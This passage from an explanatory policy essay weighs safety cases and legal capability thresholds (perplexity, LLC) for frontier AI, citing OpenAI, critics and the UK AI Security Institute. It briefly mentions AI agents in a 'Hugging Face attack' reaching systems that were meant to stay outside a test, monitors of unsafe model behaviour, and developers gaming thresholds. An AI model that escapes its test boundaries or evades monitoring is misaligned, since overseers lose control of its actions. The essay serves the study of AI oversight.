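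OpenAI has since started to put the proposal into practice. Altman said in September that the company was preparing safety cases before certain RL runs that it expected to make a model much more capable, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. It also said that during training, the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour.

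Critics doubt that safety cases can serve this purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, points out that safety engineers start by defining the system's boundaries and operating conditions, and argues that applying their methods to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difficulty, because the agents reached systems that OpenAI had meant to keep outside the test.

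In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects more broadly to schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. He argues that such a scheme would act too late, because a company can create danger before deployment, for example by letting someone steal its methods. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this problem by covering training, but his other argument applies to it fully. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so companies under pressure could carry on as before with the auditors' approval. An LLC curve could make this worse by adding precise-looking numbers to an argument that rests mainly on judgement.

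### A fixed legal threshold

A law could instead attach duties to a particular measurement, as it now does with training compute. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI suggested something similar for the industry, with common capability thresholds based on other evaluations and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the final loss of 2.40 in *Reversible Foundations* corresponds to a perplexity of about 11. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the first would focus on whether they could reliably monitor the model.

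Perplexity is simpler and much better understood than the LLC, but it already has problems as a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published the perplexity of its own models over time, but calculated it on internal code, so outsiders can't verify the figures. An auditor could avoid that problem by choosing the test text and having the developer prove the result, as in the method Liang and colleagues designed for a checkpoint's loss.

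That remedy would not work for an LLC threshold, because LLC values for different architectures would not be comparable even on the same text. A developer could also get under a legal limit by increasing γ or rescaling pairs of weights, without making the model safer. And the developer would not learn that it had crossed the limit until after training the model.

Technical standards could at least specify how to make and report the estimates. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced in October that the UK's AI Security Institute would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, partly because risks now emerge during development. The institute isn't seeking to impose requirements. This approach would suit the LLC better than a law, since developers could test a common procedure on their own models before the results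 could lead to penalties.
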